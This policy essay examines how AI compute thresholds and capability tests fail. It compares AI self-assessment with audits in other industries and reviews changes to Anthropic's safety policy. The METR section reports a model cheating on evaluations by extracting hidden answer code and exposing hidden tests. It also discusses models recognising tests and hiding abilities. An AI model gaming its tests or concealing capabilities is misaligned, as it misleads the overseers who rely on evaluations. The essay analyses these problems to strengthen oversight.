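Here *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *s* is how sharply the score responds to the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then looked at families of Llama models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, ability rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. Frontier models, meanwhile, gained 0.297 a year more than their extra compute could explain. Dividing one by the other gives the yearly saving:

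*g* = *e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 figure is the weak point because it comes from three families of four models each. Using the Llama 2 models alone would give a *g* of about 4, and using the Llama 3.1 models alone would give about 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to discard it, so their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

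*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figures. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and identified those that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The median rate of improvement across those levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights was 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of the true figure falling between 2 and 200.

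The estimates differ partly because they count different things. MIRI's figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one, and measures how quickly latecomers match an ability someone else has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that better training data may account for most of the gain, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

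A threshold meant to stop a known danger from spreading should, it seems, be based on how fast latecomers catch up. They can read published methods and train on the leader's output, so a regulator should probably plan for more than a threefold gain each year, although we can't tell from the data whether the gain is sixfold or sixtyfold.

### Whether to move it down or up

Under the drift formula, a threshold for a fixed ability has to come down. But the AI Act is aimed at "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and the compute behind those models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. To keep up with them for two years, the EU would have to raise its threshold to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶. To keep covering the abilities that used to require 10²⁵, it would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10²³ over the same two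 years, at *g* = 6. These thresholds differ by a factor of roughly 600 to 900, so the EU has to decide what its threshold is for before it can correct it.

Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10²⁶. Their main reason is that officials can evaluate only a limited number of models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. They also argue that an ability may become less dangerous once society has adapted to it, for instance because defenders have the same tools.

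That is a reasonable way to allocate a limited number of inspectors, but it doesn't contain a particular danger well. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model appears, unless defences have improved in the meantime. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, but the Commission would first have to find out what the model can do, without the threshold to identify it as one to examine.

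### Four loopholes

A developer can also make a model more capable without raising its official compute count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques for doing this, all of which developers use for ordinary engineering reasons.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
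|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Whatever the law leaves out of the count | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with an older one as its teacher | Up to about 10-fold | Cover the new model if its teacher was over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20–76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to 2 × 10²⁴ for safety |
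| Extra inference | Lets the finished model compute for longer on each answer | About 100-fold, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the extra into training compute and add it to the total |

The 15% comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as training grows. In the version Pistillo and Villalobos use, error falls with the 0.15th power of compute. Chance variation makes it hard to detect an improvement of less than about 2%, and the extra compute needed for that much is:

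0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 14.4% increase in training is the smallest that reliably produces a better model, and the threshold is rounded up from there to avoid catching trivial changes. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute.

European and Californian law already count a developer's own fine-tuning toward their compute thresholds, but there is a gap when one company trains a model and another continues the training. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission generally presumes that a modified model is a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one company spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model and another adds 2.7 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.17 × 10²⁵ is over the European threshold, but the presumption doesn't apply because the second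 company added only 30% of the original compute. The Commission can still judge the case individually if it learns of the modification.

Reuse also lets a developer train a very large "incognito" model, never release it, and sell a smaller one that learned from it. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but they don't clearly count the compute used to train the teacher that generated it. Covering every student of a large teacher seems better than cutting the threshold tenfold, because it deals with the cause. A tenfold cut would rest on savings that vary widely between experiments. One model in the examples, MiniMA, needed 50 times less compute.

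Drift caused by extra inference is the hardest to correct. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained on 10²⁶ if it used 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer. They point out that this may be too expensive for a company with millions of customers. But someone who needs only a few very good answers might be willing to pay for it. Counting training operations cannot capture this extra compute, because it is used after training ends and may be the customer's choice.

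A regulator should not simply multiply these savings by the drift in the earlier table, because that would count some gains twice. MIRI's estimate already includes post-training, and some of the efficient models behind it may be efficient because they were distilled from larger ones.

### What goes wrong with capability tests

If compute has become a poor guide to ability, the obvious alternative is to test ability directly. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

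GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
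| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The fault is in how the quantity was defined, not in how METR read it. "Tasks the model can complete" turned out to have at least three meanings, and METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the danger, since a model that breaks into its own test has shown a worrying skill, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Anyone using this measure in a rule would have to choose the scoring method before the test, because afterwards everyone would know which choice led to which decision.

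Results also vary with test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and manages what the model remembers. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Metrologists, who study measurement, would call this a failure of reproducibility. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score matters more for a safety limit because customers and attackers will use whatever tools work best.

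Sometimes the reference is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied a corrected edition of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, after Epoch found errors in 42% of them. Running a model through the old edition more times would not have corrected for those errors.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, has flaws that bias scores both up and down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A capable model could therefore lose marks unfairly on about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks during training, which raises their scores, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to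 cancel out.

Every benchmark also measures ability well only within a limited range. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, if *s*(*A* − *D*) rises from 0 to 1, the score goes from 50% to 73%. If it rises from 4 to 5, the same gain in ability moves the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a handful of faulty questions could hide. A regulator relying on a benchmark near its ceiling would see almost no change while ability kept rising. New benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of the curve, where every model scores near zero.

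A model that recognises a test could distort the result by hiding abilities or behaving better than usual. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment, though it did not report that the model had hidden any ability. METR concluded that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that only deep access to a developer's internal systems could show whether a fall in measured misbehaviour was real.

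### Guard bands, traceability and calibration intervals

Metrologists deal with imperfect instruments partly by using a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which someone acts. Suppose a policy halts the release of any model with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is 11.3 hours, but the range runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the test can't show that the model is below 16. A cautious rule passes a model only if the whole range lies under the limit, so it would treat this model as having reached the limit.

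Such caution would greatly lower the score a model needs to pass. The top of the range is about 3.5 times the estimate, and if that ratio held for other models, one would have to score below about 4.5 hours to pass a 16-hour limit. To clear GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, METR would have to bring the top of the range down to 1.4 times the estimate. Ranges of this kind narrow roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so on a logarithmic scale that would take about 13 times as many comparable tasks, and long tasks are scarce. A 16-hour limit would also be at the edge of what METR can measure reliably, since in May 2026 it called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

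Who gets the benefit of the doubt depends on which side of the limit the guard band is on. Police with speed cameras often fine only drivers clearly over the limit, because a wrongful fine is an injustice to the driver. A limit on dangerous AI should usually do the reverse and pass only systems that are clearly under it, because the people harmed by a mistaken pass are not the ones who applied for it. But a guard band covers only the uncertainty that someone has estimated. It offers no protection if METR's usual scoring rule is the wrong one, because a more generous rule puts the estimate far above the limit.

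A measurement is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons links it to an accepted reference, with the uncertainty of each step recorded. The breath sample in Virginia's interlock checks has such a chain back to the federal measurement laboratory, but AI tests have nothing similar. Ho and colleagues had to anchor their scale by assigning a difficulty of zero to WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense questions, and every other value depends on which models and tests they included. METR's hours are closer to a real unit because they refer to the time skilled people need to complete a task. When this measure failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so part of the chain led back to the company being restrained.

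A testing body could store several old models unchanged and rerun them whenever it revised a test or a harness, much as laboratories regularly check their scales with a known weight. If the models' scores moved, the revision had changed the measurement. Old models would only check the lower part of the range, though, since they fail nearly all of the hardest tasks.

Laboratories also set a calibration interval, the longest time an instrument may go unchecked. They shorten it if the instrument keeps failing its checks and lengthen it if it keeps passing. The drift formula gives an equivalent for compute thresholds. If a regulator can accept drift by a factor of *k*, the longest safe interval in years is:

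*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*

For a tolerance of *k* = 2, the regulator would have to review the threshold every 7.6 months at *g* = 3, every 4.6 months at *g* = 6, and every two months at *g* = 60. Legislatures do not keep to a schedule of that sort, although interlock technicians do.

### Who may move the threshold, and in which direction

Fixed review dates are the simplest arrangement. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. At *g* = 6, a threshold that is correct at one annual review is six times too high by the next. Erben and colleagues propose two reviews a year. They acknowledge that developers could time their training around the dates, but want developers to have fair notice because a large training run lasts two to six months. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards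 continuous assessment by an expert body that could call a review when something unexpected happens.

The EU has no timetable or formula for updating its threshold, which the Commission can amend when it sees fit. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although the rules would become enforceable in August and tens of models looked likely to exceed the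 2023 threshold within months.

An automatic formula would remove the waiting. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would follow the frontier, but a company could raise everybody's threshold by announcing an enormous run, and the formula would ignore gains in efficiency. Dividing the threshold by *g* every year would require a number nobody knows. Over two years, the range that Ho and colleagues give for *g* would mean anything from no change to a 2,500-fold cut. It might work better to lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a named dangerous ability with less compute, setting it at the amount that model used. This wouldn't require a forecast, but it would depend on capability tests, which have their own faults. The lower threshold could also cover a great many models, since by the end of 2024 there were already hundreds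 above 10²³ FLOP.

A third arrangement lets the regulator tighten a limit at once but loosen it only with the consent of an independent body. The argument is that a limit that is too tight wastes money and delays products until someone corrects it, while one that is too loose may allow irreversible harm. There is also more pressure to loosen limits than to tighten them, because the companies under a limit always have a reason to ask for a looser one, and governments that want to help those companies may support them. European law uses the same procedure in both directions. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Parliament or the member states in Council can block any change to the threshold within three months, so an urgent tightening has to wait as long as a loosening.

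Under one-way rules, limits may only ever get tighter. An outside body that is blamed for accidents but not for delays will tend to refuse every request to loosen them, so mistaken limits will accumulate. An expiry date would help. For example, an emergency cut could lapse after six months unless the same body confirmed it, so that the body would have to justify keeping the limit as well as removing it.

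Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, support a rebuttal mechanism alongside a revised threshold, according to Bertuzzi's 2025 report. A developer over the threshold could show that its model should not be classified that way, and officials would not have to raise the threshold for everyone else. This would suit a compute threshold set on the low side. But the developer would need a capability test good enough to prove its case. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer could not have rebutted a presumption that the model was over a 16-hour limit, because the model's range was 5 to 40 hours.

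## Evidence from industries that measure themselves

A developer that tests its own model to show that the model is under a limit has an interest in the result. Factories, city governments, banks and carmakers are often in the same position, because regulators rely on figures that they produce or pay for. In each of the four cases below, somebody checked such figures against an independent measurement and found that they understated the problem. Researchers tend to look where they already suspect trouble, so the cases can't show how often self-measurement goes wrong. They are better evidence of why it goes wrong, and the first two also show how much changing the arrangements can improve the measurements.

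### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. An auditor can lose its certificate for filing false reports and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area. At that price, auditors can hardly have been taking all the measurements they reported.

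Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group went on hiring its own auditors. The other group's auditors worked under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
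- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The results were most striking for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

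Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' measurements. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with more honest ones.

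Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Better measurement seems to have changed a plant's behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on it. The size of the reduction is uncertain, since it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are given less weight.

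The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons suggest that the accuracy bonus and the engineers' re-checks both helped, though neither comparison was randomised. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Roughly 30% of plants in both groups also filed no audit in a given year, so the rules had no reports from those plants to improve.

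The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and that the cleaner air and water were worth about $7,300.

### China's automated air monitors

Chinese city officials used to collect air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. The officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which were starting to include clean air. They could leave out readings from very polluted days or report lower numbers than the instruments had shown.

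Starting in 2012, the central government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent it readings in real time and published them hourly. The system also compared readings from neighbouring stations and raised an alert if they were inconsistent. New equipment measured some other pollutants, but the instruments and method for PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) stayed the same. A sudden change in reported PM10 would therefore have to come from a change in the air or in how the data were handled.

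*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. The paper describes this as a 35% rise because it divides the increase by the average after the switch, 99.5 micrograms, which means the old reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Relative to the earlier level these figures imply, about 65 micrograms, the rise is 54%.

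Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, so the air had probably not become dirtier. Cities had also switched on different dates, which makes a national event an unlikely explanation. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump separately for 74 cities and found clear underreporting in 33, including 12 where the jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. In the other 41 cities, the evidence was too weak to show that officials had underreported.

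When the switch took the data out of officials' control, the central government also began cross-checking stations and raised the minimum for a daily average from 12 hours of readings to 20. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. Automatic transmission also protects a reading only after the instrument has taken it. Chinese media have reported on people spraying water in front of monitors to clean the air around them, and a direct line to Beijing would still transmit the false result.

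### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers fail to repay. Older international rules largely fixed the amount for a company loan. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

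In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined company loans from the 45 German banks that adopted this approach. The banks moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved the models. Meanwhile, the banks also estimated the default risk of loans still under the old rule, where the estimate did not affect how much capital they needed. The table compares predicted and actual defaults from 2008 to 2012.

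| Loans from the same 45 banks | Predicted to default within a year | Actually defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined the capital needed | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate had no effect on the capital needed | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The second group of loans did not show the same error, as it should have if a recession had made every bank too optimistic. Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from several banks. For the same company in the same year, a bank's estimate was 22–29% lower if that estimate determined how much capital the bank needed.

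Banks underestimated defaults most for the loans that looked safest, where the rules are most sensitive to small changes in the estimate and the error saved the most money. In the quarter of loans that looked safest, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and about nine times as many did. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

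The models were still slightly better than those for the other loans at distinguishing companies that would default from companies that would not. An instrument can therefore rank risks well but underestimate all of them, and a supervisor who checks only the ranking will miss the error.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, but the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. The higher rates are evidence against a more innocent explanation, that the bank with the most optimistic view of a company offers it the best terms and so wins the loan. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, and they assessed the models one at a time, with too little data to reveal a pattern. The underestimates also came mostly from new loans rather than from sudden cuts to the estimates for existing borrowers, which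 supervisors would have noticed.

The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, responded in 2017 with a package called the completion of Basel III. It limits how low a bank may set its estimate for any borrower and restricts the methods the bank may use. It also adds an "output floor". A bank's required capital is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the floor, a bank's own models may not bring this total below 72.5% of what the standard approach gives. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

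A bank above the output floor can still gain by lowering its risk estimates, but once it reaches the floor, lowering them further gains it nothing. The floor also treats a bank whose loans really are safe as if it had been too optimistic. Behn and colleagues support such limits because they doubt that better models would solve the problem, even if supervisors wrote them, since banks would still adjust their lending to whatever the model rewarded. In 2021 they noted that major jurisdictions had not yet implemented the package and that bank lobbyists were resisting it.

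### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

American regulators used to approve new cars mainly on laboratory tests, in which the car follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds on rollers. Manufacturers ran most of these tests themselves. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected the test. The software used clues such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

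Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They drove three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, depending on the route, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

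An independent laboratory was therefore no protection, because the cars would have passed the standard test whoever ran it and however often. The road test succeeded because the software could not recognise it, and because the researchers measured the same gas in the same units, so the results were directly comparable.

After the discovery, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that did little. It admitted using the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. As in Gujarat, a good measurement mattered because a regulator was ready to act on it.

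### Which features changed behaviour

The four cases support five features of reliable checking, but none of them tested a feature entirely on its own.

| Feature | What happened | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the subject chooses the checker | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat, as part of a package | The effect of assignment alone |
| A common fund pays the checker | It was part of the same package, and reported pollution jumped when a bonus for accuracy began | Whether flat pay from a fund would help without the bonus or the re-checks |
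| A second checker repeats some of the work | Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate after a re-check, even at plants under the old rules | Whether the second checker stays honest for more than two years |
| Readings go directly to the authority | Reported pollution in China rose immediately and stayed higher | The effect without the new cross-checks and stricter data rules |
| The subject cannot recognise the test | Road tests exposed Volkswagen | How far the prospect of such tests deters cheating |

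Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depend on one another. If a fund paid auditors more but nobody re-checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would still have a reason to invent the readings. This is economic reasoning rather than a result of the trial, but it is a good argument against adopting only the cheapest part.

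In the bank case, supervisors examined the models before banks could use them, and the banks had to validate them every year, yet the estimates were still too low. An approved method can give wrong answers if the people using it choose its inputs.

### How much carries over to AI

The Chinese result applies best to training compute. An operation counter, like an air monitor, produces a number automatically, and the main temptation is to change that number before the regulator sees it. Sending signed readings straight to the regulator would remove that opportunity, and nuclear inspectors already use this method with some unattended instruments. Signed readings would not reveal training on chips without a counter, which is equivalent to cleaning only the air around the monitor. A power meter could provide a rough outside check, as satellites do for air monitors.

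Gujarat's arrangement also suits compute. A regulator could assign an auditor to each developer, pay it from a levy on the industry and have a second auditor repeat some of the calculations. The regulator could also check whether reports cluster just below 10²⁵ FLOP. This wouldn't prove dishonesty, because a developer may plan its training to stay under the threshold, just as a factory may clean up only as much as the law requires. In Gujarat, the repeated measurements ruled out that explanation.

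Capability tests are harder to check this way. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings was evidence against the auditor. Two honest testers of an AI model can disagree widely. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, changed sixfold depending on how it scored cheating. A re-check that differed by that much would therefore prove nothing unless both testers had agreed beforehand on the tasks, software and scoring. A regulator would first have to measure how much honest testers differ, and could then investigate reports outside that range.

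Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, enough to make random assignment meaningful, but far fewer organisations can test a frontier model. Those organisations may also need months of access to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, where a new auditor has a lot to learn. That would suit AI, but it would also give the auditor and the developer more time to become comfortable with each other.

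The bank case comes closest to a developer assessing its own model's dangers. In both, the restrained party designs a complicated test, knows more about it than the supervisor does and benefits from a low result. The difference is that banks eventually find out whether a borrower defaults. If *p* is the predicted default rate and *e* is the error a supervisor wants to detect, the number of loans needed is roughly:

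*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

This is the number of loans at which the error is twice the typical chance variation, assuming defaults are independent. For a predicted default rate of 1.8% and a true rate of 2.6%, it is about 1,100 loans followed for a year. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to learn whether its risk estimate was too low. Supervisors could still score the developer's predictions about common events, such as how often users get past a filter. A good record on those would be some reason to trust its other estimates, though a weak one if the rare dangers have different causes.

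Regulators could copy the output floor without solving this problem by requiring basic safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, whatever the developer's own tests showed. Good results could relax only the requirements beyond that minimum. The minimum would sometimes be too strict or too lax, but the developer could not lower it by choosing a more favourable test.

The Volkswagen case is more troubling when applied to capability tests, because engineers had to write the software that recognised the emissions test, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Independent testers could still be fooled, as California's laboratory was. The closest equivalent to a road test would be to examine how the model behaves in ordinary use, or to build tests from real tasks so that the model cannot tell them from ordinary use. The researchers in West Virginia knew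 which gas to measure and what the legal limit was, but someone examining a model's ordinary work must first decide what counts as dangerous behaviour, and a developer and its critics may well disagree about that.

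## AI developers' own limits and the outsiders who check them

An AI developer usually needs no outside approval to decide that its own model is safe enough to release, whereas a banking supervisor can refuse to approve a bank's risk model. The developer follows its own safety framework, a policy in which it lists the abilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it thinks they require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

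During 2026 both companies interrupted training and held back models for safety reasons. Anthropic also deleted its best-known promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic in October. The European Commission, which gained the power to enforce its rules in August, is the only one of these outsiders that can take a model off the market.

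### One company in every role

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, shows how much control a developer has over its own restraints. One of its thresholds concerns AI that can automate AI research, because such a system could speed up its own improvement. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if automation has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

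Doubling the rate is a demanding test. If developers triple both the compute they use and its efficiency in a normal year, "effective compute" grows ninefold. For the rate to double, two normal years of growth would have to happen in one, which means 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Suppose yearly growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, and the tools kept it at ninefold. They would have doubled that year's rate of progress, since ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth, yet the threshold wouldn't be crossed. Anthropic reasonably argues that such a trend may continue without accelerating. But the test still depends on how fast AI would have advanced without AI tools, which Anthropic has to estimate because nobody can observe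 it.

Anthropic's experts also run the tests and write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. The board and the trust need to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make some of the risk unavoidable.

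The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. Since April, for example, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers.

Other changes made the policy easier to satisfy. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting a model from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. The argument may be right, but Anthropic made it when it was about to have to meet the standard.

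The company also judges its own lapses. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year. It completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. Longer preparation may well produce better tests, but the company was able to extend its own deadline after missing it.

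Some protection comes from inside Anthropic. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These safeguards are more useful against a secret breach than when management openly changes the policy, because an open change leaves no breach to report.

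### The end of the pause pledge

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in the policy then in force. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of ability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, and backed this with the commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding standards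 are now recommendations.

Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost.

The remaining commitments depend on competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

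| Situation | What version 3.4 commits Anthropic to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every rival at that level can argue strongly that its own risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
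| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Commercial pressure to continue would also be greatest in that situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so the commitment in the first row may rarely apply.

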